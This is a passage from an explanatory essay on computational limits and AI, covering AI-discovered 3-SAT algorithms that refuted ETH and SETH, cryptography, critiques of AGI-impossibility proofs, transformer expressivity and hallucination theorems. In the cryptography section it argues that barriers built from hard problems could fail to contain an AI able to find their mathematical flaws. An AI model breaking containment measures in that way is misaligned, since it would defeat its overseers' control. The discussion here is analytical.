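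Szeider examined what the algorithm does rather than what the proof guarantees. The version in the appendix tries every setting of the variables unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 decimal digits. It is therefore an exhaustive search on any formula that fits in a computer. The version in the main text has a higher threshold, about 2^(10¹⁰) variables.

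Anthropic's algorithm would also overtake the best earlier algorithms only on enormous formulas, even after later work lowered the thresholds. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) gives these thresholds. For counting solutions to formulas with as many clauses as variables, improvements to the algorithm reduced the threshold from about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ clauses to about 2⁴²⁰, or 10¹²⁶. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is still about 2^(8.6 × 10⁹) variables. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm with the same basic design can overtake the earlier ones on general formulas with fewer than about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so adjusting the constants will not produce a usable version.

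A different design might do better, and Majdoddin identifies one route the proof leaves open. In November, on the Computational Complexity blog, Fortnow predicted that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the clause-learning solvers engineers already use. The refutation removed the best theoretical reason for thinking that every method for 3-SAT must take exponential time, but it did not make any real formula easier to solve.

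### What fell with the hypothesis

A stronger conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), was refuted at the same time. It says that as the clauses in a formula get longer, any saving over 2ⁿ shrinks towards nothing. Researchers had assumed ETH or SETH in hundreds of proofs that other problems are hard. For example, suppose we have n lists of 0s and 1s and want to find two that never have a 1 in the same position. SETH implied that no method is much faster than comparing all the pairs, which takes about n² comparisons. These proofs no longer support their conclusions, but as Fortnow points out, the conclusions may still be true.

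Some hardness claims that rest on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) are now false. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists problems that gain subexponential algorithms, including Independent Set, the task of picking as many people as possible from a network so that no two of them know each other. Another problem, Cluster Editing, is to add or remove at most k connections in a network so that it splits into separate groups in which everyone is connected to everyone else. Researchers had conjectured that this takes less than exponential time in k, but the conjecture seemed false because it contradicted ETH. *Cluster Editing in Subexponential Fixed-Parameter Time* (2026) revived it by showing how to turn an algorithm for 3-SAT into one for Cluster Editing.

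OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem, for which the best exact method still takes roughly 2ⁿ steps. An algorithm for 3-SAT helps with another problem only if the translation into 3-SAT doesn't add too many variables. Recording which city comes at one position in the tour takes about log n yes-or-no variables, so a natural translation of a tour of n cities needs at least n log n variables. OpenAI's algorithm reduces the exponent by a factor of only about √log n / log log n, too little to offset the extra factor of log n. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* describes the same obstacle for problems in which the solution has to be connected.

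For NP as a whole, the gap is much wider. Suppose translating a problem of size n into 3-SAT produces a formula with n³ variables. Even an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^√N steps for N variables would then take 2^(n^1.5) steps on the original problem, which is worse than 2ⁿ. Fortnow notes that solving every NP problem in subexponential time would require a 3-SAT algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of the number of variables.

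The new algorithms are even further from resolving P versus NP. For a formula with a million variables, an n³ method needs about 2⁶⁰ steps, while the new algorithms' bound would be about 2^(700,000) even if C were 1.

### Rebuilding the lower bounds

Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, propose replacing ETH with an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH). Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt suggested in 1990 that no algorithm solves every logical formula of length L in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε greater than 0. SH rules out a running time of 2^(L^0.99), for example, but allows 2^(L/√log L), so the new algorithms are consistent with it. Brunner and colleagues also prove that SH is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with the number of variables in place of L.

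Hardness results can then use the same translations as before. Suppose a translation turns a 3-SAT formula of size s into a map-colouring problem of size n = s². If someone could solve the map problem in 2^(n^0.4) steps, they could solve the formula in 2^(s^0.8) steps, which contradicts SH. The table below gives three of the results that Brunner and colleagues list. There, o(n) means anything that grows more slowly than every fixed fraction of n, and ε can be any positive number, however small.

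| Problem | Size after translation | Running time impossible under ETH | Running time impossible under SH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a network with three colours | about s | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Finding a round trip through every point of a flat network | about s² | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| Guarding a hilly terrain with as few guards as possible | about s³ | 2^o(n^(1/3)) | 2^(n^(1/3−ε)) |

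The exponents barely change, and Brunner and colleagues contrast this with a *WIRED* headline that called decades of research "irrelevant". But SH is too coarse to detect logarithmic factors in them. This weakens the lower bound for the problem of choosing one point from each of k rows of k points so that all the chosen points are connected to each other. There are kᵏ choices, or 2^(k log k), and ETH implied that no method does much better than trying them all, whereas SH does not rule out a method that takes 2ᵏ steps. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) notes that the new 3-SAT algorithms are not known to provide a faster method for this problem in general, and that Szeider proposes keeping its hardness as a separate hypothesis.

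SH can't replace SETH either, because SETH was about the exact number multiplying n in the exponent. A related conjecture about formulas with clauses of unlimited length is still open and may partly replace SETH.

SH is unproved, as ETH was, and Brunner and colleagues discuss weaker conjectures that could replace it if it turns out to be false too. Adams describes complexity theory as an extremely strong mathematical structure, which is true of its theorems. But many of the limits people draw from it depend on conjectures like these, and AI systems have now refuted two of the best-known conjectures of this kind.

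### Would it matter if P equalled NP?

Adams writes that a proof of P = NP would break all practical cryptography. Fortnow is more careful in a December post on Computational Complexity, noting that even if P equals NP, the algorithms for NP problems might be too slow to use. For example, an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps runs in polynomial time but needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps for ten variables. P and NP might also differ while SAT solvers and neural networks work well on the problems people care about.

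Fortnow believes that P and NP differ, but he would welcome a fast algorithm that proved him wrong, because it could help cure diseases and make almost everything more efficient. AI already provides some of those benefits. In November he wrote that, apart from breaking codes, we are running out of real-world problems that still need P = NP. If he is right, a proof that P and NP differ would affect almost nothing that AI systems do.

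### Cryptography

Cryptographers want problems that are hard in nearly every case, not just in the worst cases, and NP-hardness does not guarantee this. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published a code based on the NP-hard problem of finding which numbers in a list add up to a given total. Adi Shamir broke it in 1982. The code's lists had a hidden structure that made the problem much easier to solve for them than for lists in general.

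RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of factoring. The owner of a key picks two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product N and a second number. Multiplying p and q is easy, but finding them from N appears to be very hard. Anyone who found them could calculate (p − 1)(q − 1) and use it to work out the private key. Nobody has shown that factoring is NP-hard, and most experts think it is not, so even a proof that P and NP differ would not show that RSA is secure.

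In *What AI Cannot Solve*, Zhang (2026) recommends studying whether undecidability could give cryptography a firmer basis, since no AI can get round it. The main obstacle, according to Zhang, is that a code must work quickly for its legitimate users and also be hard to break for the particular keys that people generate. The theorem that no program solves every case of the halting problem does not show that any particular key is safe. Once the secret has a fixed length, an attacker can in principle try every possibility, so breaking the code is a decidable task and security again depends on how long it takes.

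Adams wrote that serious people mostly don't worry that strong AI will make cryptography obsolete. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reported that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system. They also found a better attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use.

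In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The flaws are in the underlying mathematics, so correcting a programming error will not remove them. The companies reported them to the US government and are keeping their methods secret. They say that the public faces no immediate threat and that the findings do not affect the new US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their systems to the new standards by mid-2027.

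The statement is strong evidence against Adams's confidence in cryptography as a model for containing AI, although it does not name the algorithms or give any reason to think that an NP-hard problem has become easy. The security of these systems depended on an unproved assumption that certain problems are hard in typical cases, and human experts had tried for years without finding the weaknesses. The post-quantum standards also depend on unproved assumptions. A barrier built from hard problems would have the same vulnerability, and an AI good enough at mathematics to make such a barrier necessary might also be good enough to find the flaw in it.

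## Has anyone proved that human-level intelligence cannot be learned from data?

No one has proved this. The most serious attempt is the "Ingenia theorem" in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). It shows that no fast method can learn from every source of data in a very large class. Human behaviour is only one source, and the proof gives no reason to think it is one of the hard ones.

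Van Rooij and colleagues object to the claim that machine learning will inevitably produce a human-level machine, or AGI, soon. They accept that thinking may be a form of computation, so they do not rule out AGI in principle. They define AGI as a system that can draw on any belief to solve any new problem. A person, for example, can play chess, work out why the opponent left the room angrily, and later put the scene in a novel.

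### The AI-by-Learning problem

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI from samples of human behaviour. Each sample is a pair (s, b), where s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Both are strings of 0s and 1s, and s has n bits. The samples come from a distribution D, which fixes how often each pair turns up. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s. Given a limit K on the program's length, the task is to find a program A for which

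Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n),

where the situations s come from D. Dr. Ingenia only has to succeed with probability δ(n).

The left side is how often A does something human-like. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is how often a random choice would be human-like, so A has to beat random choice by ε(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as n grows, but no faster than one over some fixed power of n. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours, four of them are human-like in each situation, and ε(n) is 1/n². Random choice is then human-like 0.39% of the time. If n is 100, A only has to be human-like just over 0.40% of the time. If δ(n) is also 1/n², Dr. Ingenia is allowed to fail in 9,999 of 10,000 attempts.

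Other conditions also make Dr. Ingenia's task easier. The samples contain no errors or bias, whereas real engineers mostly use internet text that has lost its context. She can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Some program within the length limit is certain to meet the standard, and all the candidate programs may run fast, so the only difficulty is finding a good one. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that the real task must be at least as hard as this idealised one.

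### The proof

The proof relies on the hardness of another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The input consists of samples (x, y), where x has n bits and y is a single bit, and a length limit k, with a promise that one of two things is true.

- A fast program of length at most k predicts y from x every time.
- No program of length at most k, fast or slow, is right more than 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c)) of the time, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

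The task is to say which case is true. If n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, the second case allows an advantage over coin tossing of only 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the two cases differ greatly. They can still be hard to tell apart from samples. If a good cipher produces the bits y, they look like coin tosses to anyone without the key, although a short program that contains the key predicts all of them. Van Rooij and colleagues use a 2022 result by Shuichi Hirahara, which implies that no fast method can always tell the two cases apart.

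They then show that a fast method for AI-by-Learning would give a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance.

1. Suppose that some fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each x as a situation and each y as a behaviour, and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviours, so random choice is right half the time.
3. Run the learning method on the samples, then test the program it produces on fresh samples.
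4. The learning method may succeed only rarely, so repeat step 3 many times and keep the program with the best score. If n is 100 and ε(n) and δ(n) are both 1/n², 50,000 runs will include a success more than 99% of the time. A few billion fresh samples per program are enough to tell 50.01% from 50%. These numbers are large, but they grow only as fixed powers of n.
5. If a perfect program exists, the learning method will almost certainly have found one that beats chance. If no program does noticeably better than chance, the best score will be close to 50%. The best score therefore reveals which case is true.
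6. This would be a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance, which contradicts Hirahara's result. So no fast learning method solves AI-by-Learning.

*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) points out that the contradiction depends on the unproved assumption that some problems in NP have no fast method, even one that uses randomness.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call today's systems "decoys" and expect them to be wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive they look in casual tests. They extend the conclusion to abilities such as language and reasoning, which must also handle an unlimited range of situations. They argue that learning the mind one part at a time would not help either, because a fast way to learn the parts and join them together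 would be a fast way to learn the whole. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) repeats the main point that AI systems cannot realistically have people's general abilities, because engineers build the systems in months or years.

### Guerzhoy's rebuttal

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D stands for two different things. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human behaviour. In their proof, however, D is any distribution that a fast program can sample from, because step 2 gives the learning method whatever samples the Perfect-vs-Chance instance contains. A method could learn human behaviour very well and still fail to learn the output of a cipher.

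The theorem therefore means that for every fast learning method, there is some distribution it cannot learn. Van Rooij and colleagues need to show that no fast method can learn one particular distribution, that of human behaviour. This does not follow from the theorem, because different methods may fail on different distributions, so some fast method might still learn human behaviour.

Guerzhoy shows the flaw in the proof by applying it to other tasks. Nothing in the proof is specific to people, so "human behaviour" can be replaced with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a large collection that researchers use to train and test image recognition. The proof would then show that no fast method can learn to label those photographs, yet neural networks have done so since 2012. In case someone replies that the networks were lucky with a task that really is intractable, Guerzhoy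 adds a plainly easy task, learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. The same proof would show that this task is intractable too.

The theorem also cannot apply to human behaviour alone, for a more general reason. Van Rooij and colleagues grant that some program produces human behaviour. A "learning method" that ignores its data and prints that program would solve Dr. Ingenia's problem immediately. Engineers can't use this method because nobody knows the program, but its existence means that only a whole family of distributions can be hard in the theorem's sense.

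The idealised conditions make Dr. Ingenia's task easier in several ways, but requiring the method to work on every samplable distribution makes it much harder in another. The proof therefore does not establish that the real task is at least as hard. That leaves only the conclusion that some functions are easy to compute and hard to learn, which computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. Guerzhoy's rebuttal appeared in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the theorem.

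### Could the proof be repaired?

According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij considers it significant that the theorem covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from, not all distributions. This narrows the class, but it still includes sources that produce strings no person would write. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, and what people see has the regularities of natural scenes. Proving that human behaviour is hard to learn would first require a precise mathematical description of "human-like", or a proof that human behaviour is nearly as varied as the whole class, and nobody has provided either.

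A second possible repair is to find a human behaviour that is hard to learn. Van Rooij and colleagues mention that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. If so, human behaviour includes working through ciphers by hand, and a cipher's output may be impossible to learn. Guerzhoy replies that it is far from obvious that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they write down the intermediate steps and the data include those steps, learning may become much easier. Learning may also be easy if people only carry out known algorithms and the training data contain code for them.

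Without the steps, the task may be impossible but uninteresting, because humans would fail at it too. For example, if someone encrypts messages by combining them with a secret list of random digits that they use only once, no person or machine can learn to predict the result without the list.

A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the assumptions built into a learning method before it receives any data. A convolutional neural network looks for the same small patterns everywhere in an image, so it does not have to learn separately what an ear looks like in each corner. This bias suits photographs well but would be useless on a cipher. Some bias may suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy does not claim that engineers will find such a bias, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI is inevitable.

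In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that use language. If producing such organisms is intractable unless P equals NP, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. He finds it more reasonable to doubt that P and NP differ than to accept something so unlikely. A simpler explanation, which fits his rebuttal better, is that producing such organisms was never intractable. Their evolution counts against the broad claim that creating human-level cognition is intractable, but not against the narrower claim about learning from samples, because evolution did not use samples of human behaviour.

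The performance of existing systems is also relevant, because the theorem sets such a low standard. Almost every random string of letters is gibberish, so a chatbot that gives a sensible reply to one long question in a hundred is already far above chance. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may work for trivially simple situations, but say that the resources needed become astronomical as situations grow more complex. Yet in 2026 AI systems solved complex research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. This does not refute the theorem, which is about arbitrary distributions, but it is good evidence that much of human behaviour is not among the hard distributions. AI systems may still differ from people in ways that careful tests reveal, as van Rooij and colleagues say, but the theorem is not needed to explain those differences.

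Matching human behaviour is also only one way to reach human-level ability. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and the results of games against itself, without using any human games, and beat one of the strongest chess programs of the time. Dr. Ingenia has only samples of human behaviour, so even a proof that nobody can learn to imitate people would not rule out systems that learn the way AlphaZero did.

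### The no-free-lunch theorems

People sometimes cite the no-free-lunch theorems as a proof that no learning method can be generally good. David Wolpert published the best-known version for learning in 1996. He proved that all methods do equally well on cases they have not seen, if we average over every possible world and count each world equally.

Suppose a shop was open on Monday and Tuesday, and we want to forecast whether it will be open on Wednesday and Thursday. One method forecasts that the shop will go on as before, and another forecasts the opposite. The shop could be open or closed on each of the two days, so four outcomes fit what we have seen.

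| Wednesday | Thursday | Correct forecasts, "as before" | Correct forecasts, "the opposite" |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | 2 | 0 |
| open | closed | 1 | 1 |
| closed | open | 1 | 1 |
| closed | closed | 0 | 2 |
| Average | | 1 | 1 |

Any other method also averages one correct forecast, because its forecast for either day is correct in exactly two of the four worlds. More data would not help, because even if the shop had been open for the past thousand days, the same four worlds would remain possible for the next two days and would still count equally.

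The result changes if some worlds are more likely than others. Shops tend to keep regular hours, so suppose the first world has a probability of 70% and the others 10% each. The first method then averages 1.6 correct forecasts and the second 0.4. Counting all worlds equally means assuming that we can learn nothing about the future from the past. With a million unseen cases instead of two, nearly all possible worlds would have no pattern to find, because their Kolmogorov complexity is close to the maximum.

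The theorems apply to people as much as to machines. A shopkeeper's neighbour who forecasts the opening hours would also average one correct forecast over the four worlds, so the theorems cannot show that people learn something that machines can't. Guerzhoy adds that whether learning from experience works is a fact about our universe, as David Hume argued in the eighteenth century. Anyone who claims that some task in our universe cannot be learned needs evidence about this universe, and an average over all possible universes doesn't provide it.

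### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Van Rooij and colleagues grant that the mind is computational and that perfect data exist. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith deny both in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). Rapaport (2023) reconstructs their argument in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* A shortened version follows.

1. The human brain is a complex system.
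2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts what the brain will do.
3. No mathematical model can predict a complex system well enough.
4. So human-level AI is impossible, and so is AI that exceeds human intelligence.

Landgrebe and Smith support step 3 with two properties of complex systems. Averaging such a system's behaviour over time and space loses information about it, and what it does next depends on more than the last step or two. Statistical models that assume otherwise will not fit. Language is their main example. They say no distribution could supply adequate training data for it, because speakers form and interpret each utterance according to their intentions at that moment.

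Rapaport accepts for the sake of argument that the brain is complex, but he points out that Landgrebe and Smith write of "any known type of mathematical model". Their impossibility claim needs the further premise that no other types exist, which they do not argue for. He suspects that they have overlooked possibilities elsewhere too, since they list three types of logic that a computer can handle and he names three more. Their definition of a complex system also comes close to "a system that nobody can model predictively". That makes step 3 nearly true by definition, but then it is no longer obvious that the brain is such a system. One of the books they cite on complex systems says that such systems are algorithmic.

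Step 2 is at least as doubtful. Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how a system does something, from simulation, which only has to reproduce the results. Most AI researchers want simulation. Human intelligence also varies, so a machine needs only to fall somewhere within the human range, not reproduce a particular brain. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the reliability that a mathematical proof provides, but human drivers don't have it either, and a car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be an improvement.

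The argument therefore depends on the premise that a machine must predict a brain accurately to match it. People hold conversations without being able to predict what the other person will say, so it is hard to see why a machine would need that ability.

### The infinite choice barrier

Max Schlereth's "infinite choice barrier" (2025) relies on undecidability instead. He defines AGI as an algorithm that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people do. His theorem is that for any program that answers problems, and any margin ε > 0, there is a problem on which the program's answer falls short of the best answer by at least ε. In the proof, he considers the property of answering every problem to within ε of the best answer. He argues that by Rice's theorem, no program can decide which programs have this property, and concludes that no program has it.

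That does not follow. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program doubles every number it receives, but it is easy to write one that doubles every number. If Schlereth's conclusion were true, no program would have the property, so Rice's theorem would not apply to that property.

The conclusion is still true of some sets of problems. If the problems include every question about whether a program halts, any program that always answers will get some of them wrong. But people would get some wrong too, and Schlereth's own definition of AGI requires only human-level performance. His argument depends on the much stronger premise that a general intelligence must give a nearly perfect answer to every problem.

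Schlereth also argues that a system with a fixed stock of symbols cannot form new concepts, so an AI that knew only Newton's physics could never arrive at the idea that time is relative. But new concepts do not require new symbols. Einstein explained relative time in ordinary German and existing mathematics, and a finite alphabet can spell infinitely many definitions. Another argument is that learning fails for quantities with an infinite average, such as the sizes of some rare but enormous events. One can still estimate the median of such a quantity, though not its average.

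### Systems that no amount of data can reveal

*У ИИ действительно нет пределов?* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July 2026 that researchers had found tasks that AI will never solve, however much data it gets. The study behind the report, *Adversarial dynamical systems characterize when data-driven learning succeeds or fails* (Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko, 2024), had been public for two years before *Nature Communications* published it. It considers systems that change step by step according to an unknown rule F, which takes each state x to the next state F(x). The learner receives pairs of consecutive states.

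The aim is to find measurements that change in a very simple way. Suppose that F halves a number x at every step. The measurement x is then multiplied by 1/2 each time, and the measurement x² by 1/4. In general, one looks for a measurement φ and a number λ such that

φ(xₙ) = λⁿ φ(x₀)

at least approximately, where x₀ is the starting state and xₙ is the state after n steps. These numbers λ belong to what mathematicians call the spectrum of the Koopman operator. They show which patterns in the system grow, fade or oscillate, and how fast, which makes them useful for forecasting even when F is complicated.

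For some classes of systems, Colbrook and colleagues prove that no sequence of algorithms is guaranteed to approach the right spectrum as the data increase. Algorithms that make random choices cannot guarantee more than a 50% chance of success. The proofs construct adversarial systems whose behaviour changes in ways that still fit the data, much as Putnam's sequence is constructed to make a predictor fail. Colbrook and colleagues say that such systems are not rare exceptions, because they occur in well-studied classes, including smooth systems on simple, low-dimensional surfaces.

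Some of these problems become solvable if the data grow in two ways in a particular order. For example, the learner may have to observe a fixed set of measurements for longer and longer, and only then add more measurements. Usually no single procedure can combine the two kinds of growth, because the data do not show how to balance them.

This is a limit on learning from data, but it has no direct bearing on human-level intelligence. It concerns guarantees about one mathematical object for whole classes of systems, and a human scientist with the same data would have no guarantee either. Colbrook and colleagues suggest, but do not prove, that similar instability may help explain why language models make things up. They also show that learning succeeds under conditions that many physical systems meet, and they provide algorithms with guaranteed error bounds. Their method made better long-range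 forecasts of Arctic sea ice than leading deep-learning models, and it ran on ordinary processors with a fraction of the computing resources.

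## What do the theorems say about language models?

A language model that answers without writing out intermediate steps can solve only a limited class of problems, but writing them out removes most of this limit. Other theorems show that a model that must answer every question will get some wrong. None of them shows that wrong answers have to be common, or that developers can't make them rarer.

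### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists go through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention gives each token a weighted average of information from the text up to that point, and a further calculation updates each list separately. After the last layer, the model outputs one token, adds it to the text, and runs again.

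The amount of calculation in one pass depends on the length of the text, not on how hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka (2025) found in *Hallucination Stations* that Llama-3.2-3B performs about 109 billion arithmetic operations on any 17-token prompt, whether the prompt contains a question about renewable energy or an equation to solve.

### What one pass can compute

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, proves that a single pass can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. Roughly, a problem is in TC⁰ if enough simple processors working in parallel can solve it in a fixed number of rounds, however long the input is. The formal definition uses circuits of AND, OR, NOT and MAJORITY gates. A MAJORITY gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Gates can have any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow polynomially with the length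 of the input, but the number of layers must stay the same.

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the usual proof. It replaces each part of a transformer layer with a small circuit, using majority gates for the averages in attention. The transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the whole circuit does too. This design also makes transformers fast to train, because hardware can process all positions in a text at once.

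Some problems that seem to need step-by-step work are in TC⁰. One is parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. For a 5-bit string, one layer of gates can test at the same time whether there is at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to five. The string has exactly three 1s if it has at least three but not at least four, and its parity is odd if it has exactly one, three or five. Longer strings need more gates but the same number of layers.

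Tracking shuffled cups is probably harder. Suppose five cups start in the order A B C D E, and a model must work out their final order from a long list of swaps in the prompt.

| Instruction | New order |
|---|---|
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Swap positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B C E D A |

A very simple machine can do this, since it only has to store which of 120 possible orders the cups are in. But researchers widely conjecture that the problem is outside TC⁰, according to *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024). If so, no transformer can solve it in one pass for lists of every length. Nobody has proved the conjecture, and we don't even know whether TC⁰ contains every problem in P.

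The limit also concerns lists of unlimited length. Combining 1,000 swaps in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on, gives the final result after only ten rounds. A model with enough layers could therefore handle a list of that length in one pass, if training gave it suitable weights.

### What written steps add

If the model writes down the new order after every swap, each pass only has to apply one swap to the last order written. The model can then easily track the cups however long the list is. Researchers call this written working a chain of thought, and "reasoning models" produce a lot of it before they answer.

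In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much a transformer gains from a given number of written steps. In the table, n is the length of the input. The last row comes from other work that Kolaitis and Sengupta review.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
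| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Everything that a Turing machine can solve |

The proof for the larger classes shows that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, writing one token for each of the machine's steps.

1. Each token records the machine's internal state, the symbol it has just written on its tape, and whether it moved left or right.
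2. Attention adds up all the moves so far, which gives the machine's current position on the tape.
3. Attention then finds the last time the machine was at this position. The symbol it wrote then is the one it reads now.
4. The model looks up the machine's rule for that state and symbol, and writes the next token.

The proof uses a simplified form of attention and a slightly modified way of rescaling the numbers between layers. Its weights are set by hand, so it shows what a transformer could do, not what training will produce. In practice, models do not always use their written reasoning in this way. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reports that much of this text is useless and can be removed.

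### Memory and tools

The results for written steps assume that the text can grow as long as necessary. A real model can take in only a limited amount of text, often between a few hundred thousand and a million tokens. With fixed weights and a fixed limit on its text, it has only finitely many states, like any computer with a fixed amount of memory. A model that can save notes to files and read them back doesn't have this restriction. Merrill and Sabharwal mention an earlier proof that a transformer with external memory can simulate a Turing machine.

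Tools mostly save time. To track a million swaps, a model can write a ten-line program and have an ordinary computer run it, which takes far less computation than a million passes through a large neural network. But a model with such tools is still a program, so it can't solve the halting problem or any other undecidable problem.

### "Hallucination Stations"

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. People cite proofs that hallucination is inevitable to support three different claims: that every model will make some error, that errors will be frequent, and that nobody can reduce them. The first claim would be true even if each model gave only one wrong answer in a century, which would matter little to most people.

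Sikka and Sikka base their argument on the number of operations a model performs in a single pass. For a prompt of N tokens, this is about N²d, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. They conclude that a model cannot correctly carry out a task that needs more operations than that. Their theorem is that if a prompt contains a task that takes n³ steps or more, with n less than N, the model "will unavoidably hallucinate". They add that a second model cannot in general check the first one's work, because checking is often at least as hard as the task. The argument reached a wide audience through *Wired* and reports such as Landymore's *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*.

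The main mistake is to compare the computation needed for a whole task with the computation a model does for one token. One of their examples is listing every string of k symbols, which takes exponentially many steps. But the list is also exponentially long, and the model performs another pass for every token it writes, so its total computation grows with the list. They also say that a model cannot correctly count these strings, but with a two-symbol alphabet the number is just 2ᵏ.

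Their second example, matrix multiplication, fails even for a single pass. Two 100-by-100 matrices contain 20,000 numbers, so the prompt has at least 20,000 tokens, and N² is at least 400 million. The textbook method needs only a million multiplications. The theorem's proof has a similar gap. It cites Hartmanis and Stearns's result that more time lets programs solve more problems, but the result does not show that any particular task with an n³ method needs n³ steps.

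Checking a task can also be much easier than doing it. To check a claimed product C of two matrices A and B, we can pick a random list r of 0s and 1s, multiply B by r and then A by the result, and compare this with C times r. Rūsiņš Freivalds showed in the 1970s that a wrong C fails this test at least half the time. For 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, 20 tests take about 60 million multiplications instead of a billion, and the chance of missing an error is less than one in a million. Sikka and Sikka give as their example checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest, which they say requires comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. But they assume the checker uses no bounds or rules of thumb, and people have solved far larger cases exactly with such methods.

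Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models escape the limit. One of their reasons is that each step still does the same limited amount of computation, but Merrill and Sabharwal had already proved that many such steps together can solve any problem in P. Sikka and Sikka's better reason is that the number of tokens a model may write is often far too small for a hard task. Merrill and Sabharwal agree that a polynomial number of passes through a large model is probably impractical. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle, for example, takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 discs. Writing out every move could exceed a model's token limit, although a short program can print them all.

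Sikka and Sikka also accept that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities". An agent already runs a model many times and feeds it the earlier results, so this concession applies to most of the systems that the headlines were about. The remaining limit applies to answers given without intermediate steps or tools. Even for those answers, the theorem gives no error rate, and Sikka and Sikka count a correct answer as a hallucination if the model did not properly carry out the task.

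### A truth built to contradict the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses a diagonal argument. It treats a model as any program that answers every prompt, and the truth as a function f that gives the only correct answer to each prompt. A model counts as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it disagrees with f on at least one prompt.

Let h₀, h₁, h₂ and so on be the model at successive stages of training, and let s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on be all possible prompts. As in Putnam's argument against predictors, a program can compute f by running the model and choosing a different answer. For each prompt sₙ, it chooses f(sₙ) to differ from the answers of stages h₀ to hₙ. Every stage is therefore wrong about infinitely many prompts. For example, h₁₀₀ is wrong about s₁₀₀ and every later prompt.

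Xu and colleagues conclude that hallucination is inevitable in the real world, because the formal world of their proof is part of it. This is true in a limited sense, since anyone can ask a model to name a word that it will not use in its reply, and any one-word reply will be wrong. But a person would do no better, and the proof gives no reason to think that the right answers in chemistry or tax law always differ from the model's in this way. Van Rooij and colleagues' theorem about learning human behaviour has the same limitation, because it too shows only that each learner fails on some source.

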